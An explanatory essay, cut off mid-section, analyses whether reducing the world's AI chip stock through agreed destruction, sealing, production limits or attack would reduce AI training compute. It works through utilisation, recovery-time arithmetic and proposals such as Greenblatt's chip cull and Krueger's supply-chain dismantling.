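# Would Reducing the World's Stock of AI Chips Reduce AI Training?

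## What chip stock and training compute are, and how they are linked

AI chips, also called accelerators, are processors built for the matrix arithmetic of neural networks. Companies use them to train and run AI models. More computation in training has tended to produce more capable models, so some proposals for slowing AI development target the chips themselves. States would agree to destroy part of the world's supply, switch it off under inspection, or stop adding to it. In some versions, one state forces the loss of chips on another. Other proposals leave the chips in place and set use limits, which are restrictions on what owners may do with their chips, such as a ceiling on the size of a training run.

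Halving the number of chips would not necessarily halve the amount of training. At any moment some chips are idle, many are used for work other than training, and those used for training reach only part of their rated speed. An owner who loses chips can therefore use idle ones, move others to training, and get more speed from those already training. The effect of a cut depends on how many chips exist, how they are being used, and how close they run to their rated speed.

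### What the chips do

The leading AI chips are Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell GPUs (descendants of graphics processors), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium series. A single chip draws about 1,000 watts at full load, and a frontier project needs tens to hundreds of thousands of them, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware.

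In training, the chips pass batches of text or other data through the model and compare its predictions with the data. They then calculate how much each of the model's parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) contributed to the error, change the parameters slightly, and repeat the process with the next batch. This goes on for weeks or months. Training compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as single multiplications or additions. Training a language model of the usual design takes about six FLOP per parameter for every token, or word fragment, of training data, so a model of 500 billion parameters trained on 20 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Because the chips have to exchange results at every step, developers prefer to put them in one place or connect them with very fast links.

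Inference is running a trained model. Answering a user's question is inference, and so is having a model attempt thousands of practice problems so that the developer can train on the best attempts. The parameters stay fixed during inference, so each token takes about a third of the arithmetic it would take in training.

Developers also use chips for research experiments, training many smaller models to test changes in design or data before committing to a large run. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) notes that most of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to such experiments, not to final training runs. Because these experiments are usually small training runs, they should be counted in any total of training compute, even though developers don't release the resulting models.

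### Counting in H100-equivalents

AI chips differ so much in speed that the number of chips is a poor measure of their total computing power. The common unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e), based on Nvidia's H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database divides the peak number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, then multiplies the ratio by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 can perform about 2.3 times as many of these operations per second as an H100, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100e.

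Most chips now in service rate lower. The unit and H100e figures that Epoch AI published in January 2026 imply about 0.32 H100e for Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, 0.77 for Huawei's Ascend 910C, and 0.15 for the H20, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market under American export rules. An agreement that counted units would encourage owners to hand over their weakest chips, since a million H20s equal only 150,000 H100e. The two counts are also easy to confuse because cumulative world sales by the end of 2025 happened to be roughly 20 million by either measure.

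H100e measures a chip's peak arithmetic but leaves out memory and the speed of the links between chips, which both matter a great deal in inference. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, rated chips by how many requests from AI agents they could serve at once. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an account in the Russian technology press, reports that one Nvidia GB300 matches eight of the older H200 on that index, a far wider gap than in peak arithmetic, and that Blackwell chips supply about 73% of the world's capacity for agentic inference but only half of its peak arithmetic. The same cut in H100e could therefore reduce the capacity to serve users by much more or much less, depending on which chips were removed. H100e is a better guide to training capacity, because arithmetic is more often the bottleneck in training.

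### The present stock and who holds it

Chip stock means all AI chips installed and usable at a given time. It trails sales because chips wait weeks or months for installation. Roughly 20 million H100e had been sold by the end of 2025, of which about 16 million were in operation if the wait is one quarter, or about 12 million if it is two. These figures come from Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). The total for mid-2026 can only be extrapolated. Multiplying the some 12 million H100e sold by mid-2025 by the 2.6-fold growth in peak capacity that Li estimates for the following year gives about 31 million sold. This result is rough because the two inputs come from different editions of the data.

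The sales figures themselves are uncertain, with most 90% intervals in the sales database spanning a factor of about two. The database covers only the five largest chip designers (Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei). It also doesn't subtract retired chips, though doing so would make little difference because the stock is so new.

Ownership is concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, by the estimate of Epoch AI. Google alone owned about a quarter, or five million H100e, and Meta about a tenth. Owners are often not the users, however. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their chips from cloud companies, while Google rents out part of its fleet and runs advertising and search on another part. Epoch AI gives these median estimates of what the leading developers used in December 2025,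 for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | H100e in use | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The medians add up to 6.1 million H100e, or 38% of a running stock of 16 million. The rest serves smaller developers, recommender systems, image and video generation, science and other uses. A cut that fell entirely on those users could remove half of the world's chips without affecting any frontier training run.

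Since 2022, about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to the customs-based estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chips* overview. The chips located in a country differ from those its firms own or use, because American firms build data centres abroad and Chinese firms rent capacity from Western clouds. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* cites a supply-side estimate of 2.7 million H100e for China that includes smuggled chips and rented Western capacity, while Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* data exclude smuggled chips from the Chinese figure.

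### From chips to training compute

Effective training compute is the FLOP actually performed in training over a period, after idle time, other uses and inefficiency have taken their toll. It is the product of six factors:

effective training compute = chips × peak rate × time × occupancy × training share × MFU

In symbols, E = N · p · T · o · s · u. The number of chips, N, and the peak rate of each, p, together make up the chip stock. When the stock is counted in H100e, p is the same for every unit, about 2 × 10^15 8-bit operations per second. T is the length of the period in seconds. The theoretical maximum for a year is N · p · T, which is about 10^30 FLOP for a stock of 16 million H100e.

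Occupancy (o) is the share of time in which a chip is running any job at all. Chips stand idle between jobs, during repairs, while they wait for power or networking, and when owners hold them in reserve for peaks in demand. Outsiders can seldom observe occupancy, and the uncertainty is large enough to outweigh other estimates. ChinaTalk's calculation for China, which estimates the number of chips from the work they do, shows the difficulty. It starts from a workload that would need about 558,000 H100e in inference and training clusters and assumes that 20% of the whole fleet is operating at a given moment, which gives a fleet of 2.8 million H100e. Its assumed range of 10% to 30% would put the fleet anywhere from 5.6 million down to 1.9 million, so the close match between 2.8 million and the supply-side count only weakly confirms either number.

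Training share (s) is the share of occupied chip time that goes to training rather than to serving users or other work. OpenAI used about half of its compute in 2025 for research and development and about half for inference, but the mix may be very different on chips that frontier developers do not use. Training and inference also overlap, because models run inference to generate practice attempts for their own further training. A strict count of training FLOP leaves out that inference and so understates the compute that went into the model.

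Model FLOP utilisation, or MFU (u), is the share of a chip's peak rate that goes to the arithmetic the model needs during training. The rest goes to waiting for data from memory or other chips, repeating calculations to save memory, and recovering from failures. MFU depends on which peak it is measured against. Halving the precision roughly doubles a chip's peak rate, so a run in 16-bit numbers that reaches 40% of the 16-bit peak reaches only about 20% of the 8-bit peak used to define H100e. An estimate that combines an H100e count with a published MFU will therefore be wrong by a factor of about two if one uses the 8-bit peak and the other the 16-bit peak.

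If occupancy were 80%, the training share 30% and MFU 35% (illustrative values), their product would be 8.4%, and the 16 million H100e would perform about 8 × 10^28 FLOP of training in a year.

The identity treats the stock as uniform, but sites differ in occupancy, training share and MFU, so a more accurate version sums over sites. If a cut removes only idle chips, average occupancy rises and training compute is unchanged. Losing a dedicated training cluster reduces training compute by a larger percentage than it reduces the stock, at least until the owner moves other chips to training.

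### Total training, the largest run, and algorithms

The product above is the total training compute for every run and experiment in the world. The size of the largest single run depends on different factors. The largest run known to Epoch AI as of July 2026, which trained xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, well under 1% of the illustrative annual total. The largest data centre by computing power at that time, which Amazon runs for Anthropic at New Carlisle in Indiana, had about 700,000 H100e. At an MFU of 35% against the 8-bit peak, that site could repeat the Grok 4 run in about twelve days.

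The size of the largest training run depends on how many well-connected chips one developer can gather and how long it is willing to wait. About a third of the past growth in training compute has come from longer runs, about 40% from more chips and 27% from better ones, according to an Epoch AI analysis that IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites. A developer with half the chips can compensate by training for twice as long. If a 90% cut left 1.6 million H100e of the end-2025 running stock, and all of them were used for a single run for 100 days at 35% MFU, that run would reach about 10^28 FLOP, some twenty times Grok 4. A deep cut would therefore leave room for record-breaking runs for a while, but frontier training would soon reach the new limit if it kept growing at its recent rate of about five times a year.

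Algorithm-adjusted compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in algorithmic efficiency, which is the factor by which the computation needed for the same result has fallen. Many papers call it "effective compute", which is easily confused with effective training compute. Other things equal, halving the chip stock halves algorithm-adjusted compute at first, but it returns to its old level once algorithms become twice as efficient, even if nobody adds a chip. A policy can therefore hold down FLOP without holding down capability.

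### How large a cut owners can offset

The offset is the part of a cut in chip stock that owners make good through higher occupancy, training share or MFU. Write c for the fraction of the stock removed, and mark the values before and after the cut with 0 and 1. Peak rate and time cancel out, which leaves the fraction of training compute that survives:

E₁ / E₀ = (1 − c) × (o₁ s₁ u₁) / (o₀ s₀ u₀)

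In an illustrative case, occupancy stays constant, and before the cut the training share is 30% and MFU is 35%. Halving the stock alone would leave 50% of the original training compute. If the owners then raise the training share to 50% and MFU to 40%, training compute recovers to 0.5 × (0.50 × 0.40) / (0.30 × 0.35), or about 95%, of its original level, recovering roughly nine-tenths of the loss.

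The break-even cut is the largest one that owners can offset in full. Setting the surviving fraction to 1, with every factor at its ceiling after the cut, and solving for c gives:

c* = 1 − (o₀ s₀ u₀) / (o_max s_max u_max)

If the training share can rise to at most 100% and MFU to at most 50%, c* is 1 − 0.105/0.50, or 79%. A cut smaller than this need not reduce training at all. Beyond 79%, each further chip removed lowers the maximum possible training compute, but a 90% cut still leaves up to 48% of the original training compute, compared with 10% if training fell in proportion to the stock. To be sure of reducing training compute to a tenth of its original level, states would have to remove about 98% of the stock.

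Most of the slack in this example comes from the training share. A rise in MFU alone could offset a cut of up to 30%, and a move of all chips to training alone could offset 70%. The result also depends heavily on the starting point. The same ceilings give these figures for other starting values, again as illustrations:

| Training share before | MFU before | Break-even cut | Most that a 90% cut leaves |
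|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 35% | 79% | 48% |
| 50% | 35% | 65% | 29% |
| 50% | 45% | 55% | 22% |
| 70% | 45% | 37% | 16% |

A training share of 100% would leave no chips to serve users. If owners will not raise the share above 60%, the break-even cut in the first row falls from 79% to 65%. If occupancy could instead rise from 60% to 90%, the break-even cut would rise from 79% to 86%.

The formula compares training after the cut with training before it, which is the right way to tell whether training will fall. As a measure of the difference the cut makes, it overstates the slack, because owners might have raised MFU or shifted chips to training anyway. Those improvements would have increased training by the same proportion with a larger stock, so only improvements caused by scarcity should count as offsetting the cut.

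### Ways of reducing the stock

Destruction removes chips permanently, and the owner can recover only by buying new ones. Without a limit on new chips, destruction therefore only delays the owner, and the delay may be short. The world's stock tripled during 2025, so about 13 million H100e were sold that year. At that pace, new sales would replace half of the end-2025 total in about nine months.

Switching chips off under seal leaves the hardware intact but reduces its occupancy to zero. States may find this easier to accept because they give up nothing permanently, but an owner who breaks the seals can restore the old capacity within days or weeks. This risk shrinks as the sealed chips age if others keep building better ones. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the median time between the release of a leading AI chip and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years. If chip production has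 stopped everywhere, sealed chips keep their relative value for longer.

Under non-replacement, states halt additions to the chip stock and let existing chips wear out. This barely reduces the stock at first, because most chips in service are less than two years old and AI hardware generally lasts several years. But it does prevent growth, and if the stock had stayed constant over the year to mid-2026, it would have been 38% of its actual size by the end. Non-replacement also gives owners time to raise occupancy and MFU while the stock isn't growing.

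In a forced loss, through a military attack or sabotage, the attacker picks the chips, whereas in an agreed cut the owner does and will tend to give up old, weak or idle hardware. An attacker goes for large sites whose location is known. These sites matter for the largest run, though each is a small part of the whole. New Carlisle, for example, had around 500,000 H100e at the end of 2025, about 3% of the running stock. Much of the rest is harder to find, and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) could trace only 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity to particular systems. An attack on power lines, cooling or networks may also leave the chips unharmed, in which case it lowers occupancy only until repairs are finished. Because the victim has not agreed to limit how it uses its chips, it can turn every remaining one over to training, so the ceilings in the break-even formula are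 closer to a forecast for a forced loss than for an agreed one.

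## The case for destroying chips and limiting new ones

The main argument for destroying chips is that inspectors can easily verify the destruction. This matters because a government that agrees to slow AI will want to check that its rivals are slowing too. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, has proposed that the United States and China each destroy a fraction of their chips once AI reaches some level of capability. He offers this as an answer to people who think no deal between the two countries to slow AI could be enforced. Inspectors can watch a chip being shredded, and it can never be used for training again. To confirm that a working chip is not advancing AI capabilities, they would have to know what it computes for as long as the agreement lasts.

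Greenblatt thinks a well-executed agreement on how chips are used would probably be better than destroying them, because both countries could keep their chips for safety research or ordinary economic activity. They could fall back on destruction if they could not agree on how to inspect use, or did not trust the inspections. His proposal also cites "Cull the GPUs", a post by Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about AI.

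An equal percentage cut would preserve the ratio between the two countries, leaving the American stock about seven times the Chinese one. That might make the deal easier to sell in Washington than in Beijing, although the absolute gap would halve. Each side would also need a fairly accurate count of the other's chips, and errors would matter more with a deeper cut. Greenblatt expects intelligence agencies to get an accurate enough count, partly because he doesn't expect serious concealment until late.

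### Forced cuts

States can also lose chips without agreeing to it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, now Meta's head of superintelligence, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. Any state that tried to gain dominance through AI would expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They might start with covert cyberattacks and go as far as striking data centres if milder measures failed. If the threat deters the project, no state loses any chips.

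Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued in *Time* in 2023 that states should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike to uphold an international moratorium. A commenter on *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the 2025 paper (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), thought the paper's proposal was broadly similar to Yudkowsky's. The commenter thought the crucial difference was the paper's escalation ladder, a graded series of responses that Yudkowsky had not offered.

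Unlike an agreed reduction, an attack takes chips from only one side, which shifts the balance between the rivals and gives the victim a strong reason to rebuild quickly, in places that are harder to find or hit. The victim is also free to buy replacements, which would not take long to make at the present scale of production. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped Google TPUs equivalent to 2 million H100s, according to Epoch AI, or nearly three times the capacity of New Carlisle, the largest data centre known in mid-2026. Buildings, transformers and cooling would take longer to replace than chips, so an attacker who wanted a lasting effect would do better to destroy them as well.

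The attacker also can't inspect the damage, so it has to guess how many chips are left and may strike again to be sure. After an agreed cut, both sides know roughly how many remain.

Some plans combine agreement and force. In *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's scenario for a negotiated slowdown, the United States and China would each place their data centres within the other's reach. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* describes this arrangement, called Mutually Assured Compute Destruction. The United States puts nearly all its data centres in Mongolia, and their chips need encrypted "continue" messages from China to keep running. China puts its own in Canada and depends on messages from the United States. If either country catches the other cheating, it stops sending the messages and destroys the other's data centres.

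Forethought worries that if detection takes several days, rapid AI progress could be over by then, or the cheating side could copy its models and research results to another site before it loses its chips. A cut in chips used as a punishment therefore has to come very soon after the violation, whereas Greenblatt's cut can proceed at whatever pace the inspectors need.

### How fast a single cut fades

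A loss of chips, whether by treaty or by attack, matters less over time if factories keep making more. How much less depends on how fast the stock would have grown without the loss.

Let S₀ be the stock just before the cut and g the factor by which it would otherwise grow each year. After t years it would be S₀ · g^t, which means that new chips would have added S₀ · (g^t − 1). If a cut removes the fraction c and leaves chip output untouched, the stock after t years is:

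S(t) = (1 − c) · S₀ + (g^t − 1) · S₀ = (g^t − c) · S₀

The stock is back to its old level when g^t − c equals 1, which gives the time to regain the loss:

t = ln(1 + c) / ln g

The stock as a share of what it would have been without the cut is S(t) / (S₀ · g^t) = 1 − c / g^t.

In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario *AI 2027*, Dean (2025) expected the stock to grow by a factor of 2.25 a year through 2027. He multiplied yearly growth of 1.35 times in chip efficiency by 1.65 times in the volume of chips produced. At that rate the stock grows by half in six months, so new chips would replace a 50% cut in exactly six months and a 90% cut in about nine and a half months. One year after a 50% cut, the stock would be 78% of what it would have been without the cut.

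His forecast has proved slightly low so far. He expected 18 million H100e by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI later counted about 20 million. The latest figures also point to faster growth. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly 6-fold in 2023. Signs of further slowing are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. These rates are for sales, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate. The 2.5-fold rate is also close to the 2.6-fold growth in total capacity that Li found for the most recent year. An older Epoch AI estimate had total capacity growing 3.3-fold a year since 2022.

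| Growth of the stock per year | Cut | Time to regain the old level | Share of the uncut stock after one year | After two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25 times | 50% | 6.0 months | 78% | 90% |
| 2.25 times | 90% | 9.5 months | 60% | 82% |
| 2.5 times | 50% | 5.3 months | 80% | 92% |
| 2.5 times | 90% | 8.4 months | 64% | 86% |
| 3.3 times | 50% | 4.1 months | 85% | 95% |
| 3.3 times | 90% | 6.5 months | 73% | 92% |

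At all three growth rates, owners recover from a 50% cut in less than the nine months it would take if sales stayed at their 2025 pace. A much deeper cut adds little delay. With growth of 2.5 times a year, destroying 90% of the world's chips instead of 50% postpones recovery by about three months.

The number of missing chips stays the same, at least until their owners would have retired them anyway, but they make up a smaller and smaller share of a growing total. If the stock grows 2.5-fold a year, a 90% cut returns it to its level 30 months earlier. A year later the stock is six months behind where it would have been, and a year after that it is two months behind. A 50% cut sets the stock back nine months at first, three months after a year, and one month after two years.

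Training during the first year depends on the total chip time available that year, not on the stock at the end. Over the year, a 50% cut removes 31% of the chip time that owners would otherwise have had, and a 90% cut removes 55%. These figures don't account for owners bringing idle chips into use or moving chips from other work to training.

The assumption that output stays the same could be wrong, since output could rise or fall. Scarcity would raise chip prices, and chipmakers would want to produce more, but they could not do so quickly. Dean expected advanced packaging, which joins processors to memory, and high-bandwidth memory to limit production through 2027. But companies that had just lost half their chips would also lose revenue, and investors might hesitate to pay for new ones that a government could destroy the next year. Installation would probably go faster than usual, because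 an agreed cut would leave empty racks with power and cooling already connected.

A short-lived cut can still be worth making if it comes at the right time. Greenblatt ties his proposed cut to a level of AI capability, and the few months of delay might come when governments most need to test systems or negotiate something better. A cut made too early has much less effect by the time it is needed. Destroying half the chips a year before the critical moment would still leave 80% of the stock otherwise expected by then.

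### Limiting production as well

The idea of slowing AI by restricting chip factories predates the current boom. In *Slowing Moore's Law*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern argued that global regulation of chip factories could delay brain emulation, which means running a copy of a human brain on a computer. Cutting-edge factories are few and expensive, and in his view states could attack them but terrorists could not. *What if we stopped making GPUs for a bit?*, a short forum post, asked what would happen if GPU production fell by 95% for a few years, and guessed that a voluntary halt might gain a few months or a year. A reply pointed out that this amounted to asking Nvidia to stop being a business, and that any company that kept making GPUs would profit enormously.

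The same arithmetic gives an idea of what a 95% fall would do. If a policy destroys the fraction c of existing chips and also lowers future output by the fraction f, the stock as a share of what it would have been is:

[(1 − c) + (1 − f) · (g^t − 1)] / g^t

As time passes, g^t becomes large and this share approaches 1 − f, which depends on the limit on production but not on the size of the initial cut. The table gives the share for several policies, assuming the stock would otherwise grow 2.5-fold each year and ignoring wear and retirement.

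| Policy | At once | After one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy 50%, output untouched | 50% | 80% | 92% | 97% |
| Destroy 90%, output untouched | 10% | 64% | 86% | 94% |
| Destroy nothing, lower output by 95% | 100% | 43% | 20% | 11% |
| Destroy 50%, lower output by 95% | 50% | 23% | 12% | 8% |
| Destroy 90%, halt output | 10% | 4% | 2% | 1% |

After about nine months, cutting chip output by 95% without destroying any chips would leave a smaller stock than destroying 90% of existing chips without limiting output. But the stock would still grow by about a quarter over two years, so training could continue at or above today's level. To bring training below its present level and keep it there, states would have to both destroy chips and limit new ones.

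The fullest proposal for doing both is David Krueger's *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain* (2026). Krueger, an AI researcher, proposes that governments get rid of advanced chips and the factories that make them. He wrote it that April after watching a documentary that presented the public with a choice between locking AI down, which might mean spying on everybody, and letting it spread, which would risk terrorists using it to make biological weapons. He thinks removing the hardware is a third option because progress in AI now depends on huge investment in hardware, and governments would have much less reason to watch what people do with computers once it was gone.

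Krueger argues that his proposal is feasible because so few companies can make advanced chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced ones, and relies on knowledge that no single employee has. Samsung and Intel may be a few years behind, and China's SMIC further back. TSMC depends on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. Only ASML in the Netherlands builds these, with optics from Zeiss in Germany. Krueger also lists the mines at Spruce Pine in North Carolina, though these supply very pure quartz for the crucibles in which manufacturers melt silicon, not the silicon itself. Nearly all of this supply chain is in the United States or allied countries. The finished chips go mostly to data centres, which are hard to hide because they need so much power and cooling.

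Under Krueger's plan, governments would buy out the companies and pay people who hand in unaccounted-for chips, perhaps well above the market price. Countries would need ways to check on each other. They might also have to monitor former industry workers in case they secretly resumed their work, but he doesn't think this would come close to mass surveillance. An agreement between the United States and China might be enough to get other countries to join. He sees the United States as the main obstacle, since it is ahead and racing hardest.

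He also concedes that the plan gets weaker with every year of delay. Chip-making technology spreads, more advanced chips are already in use, and the models people can run on leftover chips become more powerful. He fears that if governments wait until a disaster forces them to act, they will turn to mass surveillance or bombing data centres.

Although the list of companies is short, it is hard to determine how far back in chip technology the ban would have to reach. Krueger admits that governments might need to cover older technology, and that this gets harder the older the technology is. TSMC made Nvidia's A100 without EUV machines, and that chip is still rated at about a third of an H100's performance. Older factories could therefore still make useful AI chips if every EUV machine were destroyed, although developers would need about three times as many chips, with more power and more links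 between them. A lasting limit would have to cover those factories too, or at least the packaging and high-bandwidth memory needed to turn their output into AI chips.

Limiting packaging and memory would spare most other electronics. Dean estimated that AI chips took up at most 3% of the output of TSMC's leading production lines in 2023, and would need no more than about 40% by 2027 even if their production doubled every year. In contrast, most advanced packaging capacity already went to AI.

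### How long a dismantled industry would take to rebuild

AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* proposes slowing research on algorithms while allowing compute to grow under supervision. In the discussion under its announcement, one commenter asked why governments with enough political will for that could not simply dismantle the chip supply chain. In the commenter's proposal, they would destroy a large part of the existing GPUs, the factories, the EUV machines and the equipment for building EUV machines, and break up the teams so that the knowledge disappeared. If the agreement later collapsed and everyone raced again at full speed, the commenter expected that rebuilding the industry and training cutting-edge AI would take 10 to 20 years, which states could use to restore the agreement.

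The commenter gives no calculation for the 10 to 20 years, and the figure depends heavily on how thoroughly the factories are dismantled. If engineers keep in touch, or if older factories survive, rebuilding starts with much more already in place. The commenter does identify an advantage over destroying chips alone. If an agreement fails after a 90% cut that left the factories intact, the world has lost less than a year of chip growth, but the setback is far longer if the factories and the people who know how to run them are gone too.

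Another commenter, who had worked on the scenario for months, preferred a milder version called "Plan A*". Governments would let algorithmic research continue but slow it by restricting the supply of compute, instead of building many data centres and trying to stop algorithmic progress. The commenter guessed that in many cases this alone would gain 15 to 30 years, though that depends on how much algorithmic research needs chips. Restricting supply does have a practical attraction, which the advocate of dismantling described. Regulators deciding whether a new training method is dangerous would face disputes between companies and countries, slow diplomacy and evidence that is hard to interpret. The advocate trusted governments much more to control GPUs, factories and lithography machines, because these are physical objects.

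A member of the AI Futures Project replied that dismantling might be as good as Plan A or better, but that it could make secret projects more dangerous. A secret project with 100,000 GPUs would gain little advantage in a world full of legal data centres, but might get ahead of everyone in a world that had given them up, especially if it had years to improve its algorithms. The commenter thought that governments frightened enough to destroy their own chip industry would not risk a secret project, and put the chance that spies would uncover one at over 70%. Another commenter disagreed about the incentives, arguing that each power can gain by secretly building stronger AI than the agreement allows, however low the two of them set the limit. Someone else objected that a long pause without capable AI systems would achieve less than Plan A, because nobody could use such systems to work on safety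 in the meantime.

Some proposals would limit growth without dismantling anything. Continuations' *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence* calls for the United States and China to limit how many gigawatts of data centres they add, and acknowledges that this is a coarse limit. Power is easier to observe than chips, but newer chips do more computing per watt. Dean forecasts that the power needed per H100e will fall from 750 watts for chips made in 2025 to 550 watts for those made in 2027. In the same forecast, AI data centres draw 15 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to run 18 million H100e. With 2027 chips, the same 15 gigawatts would run about 27 million. A complete freeze on new power would therefore still let the stock grow by half as owners replaced their hardware, unless the agreement also limited replacement.

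### How long existing chips would last

If production stopped and nobody destroyed anything, the stock would fall only as chips wore out. The commenter who proposed dismantling the supply chain believed that GPUs mostly break after about five years of use, but gave no source. A GPU's lifespan is hard to estimate partly because owners usually retire chips for reasons other than failure. Trail of Bits' *What would you do with that old GPU?* (2024) found that Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure had dropped ten-year-old server GPUs, while Amazon's cloud had not. Many were still installed and working. They had become useless for machine learning because GPU power roughly doubled with each new generation, every 18 to 24 months. A halt in production would remove that reason for retirement, so owners would probably keep their chips much longer.

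Evidence on how often chips fail comes from large training runs. In *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days on a cluster of 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs caused 148 of them, and faults in the GPUs' memory caused another 72. If each of those 220 faults had permanently disabled a GPU, Meta would have been losing about 9% of the cluster's GPUs a year. The true rate was probably lower, since operators can often clear a fault by restarting or repairing the machine. But the data cover only a few weeks on new hardware, so they can't show how failures increase with age.

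If 9% of the remaining chips failed each year, 75% would still be working three years after production stopped and 62% after five. The result is similar at first if every chip lasts exactly five years, because the stock is young. If the stock has been growing 2.5-fold a year, 60% of the chips are less than a year old and 84% are less than two. So 84% would remain after three years and 60% after four. That last 60% would all fail during the fifth year.

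Under either assumption, a halt in production would leave most of today's chips running for at least three years. Governments that wanted training to fall quickly could not wait for chips to wear out, so they would also need to destroy chips. In the longer term, wear would help them, because a secret project would have no legal supply of replacements and would have to keep its machines running with parts from failed ones.

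### What destruction would cost

Chips are expensive, but cost alone would not rule out a cut. Dean's forecast puts the total cost of ownership, which covers more than the chip, at about $20,000 per H100e for chips made in 2026. At that price, replacing half of the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025 would cost $200 billion, or less than three months of AI capital spending, which is approaching $1 trillion a year according to Epoch AI. Buying out the whole stock would cost $400 billion, not counting the factories. By the end of 2027, Dean expects 100 million H100e at $15,000 each, so the same buyout would cost $1.5 trillion, nearly four times as much, even though each unit of computing power would be cheaper.

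Owners would lose least by handing over their oldest chips. In the last quarter of 2025, a dollar bought 2.33 times as much computing power when spent on Nvidia's GB300 as on the H100 or H200, according to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*. An owner could replace a destroyed H100 with equivalent GB300 capacity for about 43% of the H100's price, and use less power. The low replacement price would also make the cut in computing power easier to reverse, unless new chips were restricted too.

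Share prices could fall by much more than the value of the hardware, since investors have paid for growth they expect. The advocate of dismantling the supply chain accepted that doing so would cause a huge crash, but argued that AI Futures Project's Plan A would also cause one, because it begins with a temporary shutdown that investors might not expect to end. The advocate guessed that the crash when Plan A was announced would be 30% to 50% as large as the one from dismantling the supply chain. A critic replied that the long-term costs differ by far more than this, because delaying rapid economic growth by a hundred years is much worse for investors than delaying it by ten, and Plan A would allow a good deal of growth in the meantime.

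The most basic objection is that destroying chips also takes them away from people who are not building frontier AI. One reader of Greenblatt's proposal suggested modeling it on the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow reduced their nuclear arsenals. Another replied that surplus warheads contribute almost nothing to the economy, while even very old GPUs can do useful civilian work. Leading developers use only about 38% of the world's running chips. If they could outbid other users for the chips that remained after a cut, most of the loss would fall on uses that negotiators had no reason to target.

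Krueger argues that consumers would give up little except AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much in recent years. That is plausible for those devices, but critics of his post pointed out that medicine, finance and scientific research also rely on advanced computing. The harm to these fields would depend on which chips the limit covers. Ordinary servers and older processors could stay in use under a ban on AI accelerators, but a laboratory that uses accelerators to predict protein structures would lose them. Inspectors who check only that chips no longer exist could not make an exception for it.

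## How much more work the remaining chips could do

Owners can offset part of a cut by raising occupancy and MFU, without taking chips away from other work. How far either can rise depends on what causes the current losses, because only some of those losses shrink when there are fewer chips.

### What keeps MFU below 100%

Part of the loss comes from the chip itself. Nvidia rates the H100 at 989 trillion FLOP per second (TFLOP/s) in 16-bit arithmetic, but the rating assumes a clock speed of 1,830 MHz, which the chip cannot hold under heavy load. *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* (Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues, 2026), a study by Nvidia engineers, reports an average of 1,352 MHz during sustained matrix multiplication, or 74% of the assumed speed. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a paper on filtering training data, cites 794.5 TFLOP/s as the highest rate achievable in practice, or 80%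 of the rating. Training also includes slower steps than matrix multiplication, so the highest rate it can achieve is lower still.

The arithmetic units also stand idle while numbers arrive from memory. Large matrix multiplications reuse each number many times, so memory seldom slows them down, but other steps do little arithmetic on each number they fetch. During such steps, a monitoring tool can show high "GPU utilisation" (usually the share of time the chip is executing anything) while MFU drops, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) points out. If the intermediate results of a training step don't fit in memory, the developer can discard them and recalculate them later. Recalculating them for the whole model takes about eight FLOP for every six that count towards MFU, which caps MFU at 75% before any other loss.

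*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, puts the overhead of communication between chips at about 10–15% with 64 GPUs under one common way of dividing a model. Scattering a job at random across a 512-GPU cluster can make the job run two to three times slower.

Developers also divide large models into stages, with each group of chips holding some of the layers and passing its results to the next group, as on an assembly line. The later stages stand idle while the line fills and the earlier ones while it empties. If a pipeline has p stages and the developer splits each training step into m small batches, the standard schedule leaves chips idle for this share of the time:

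idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1)

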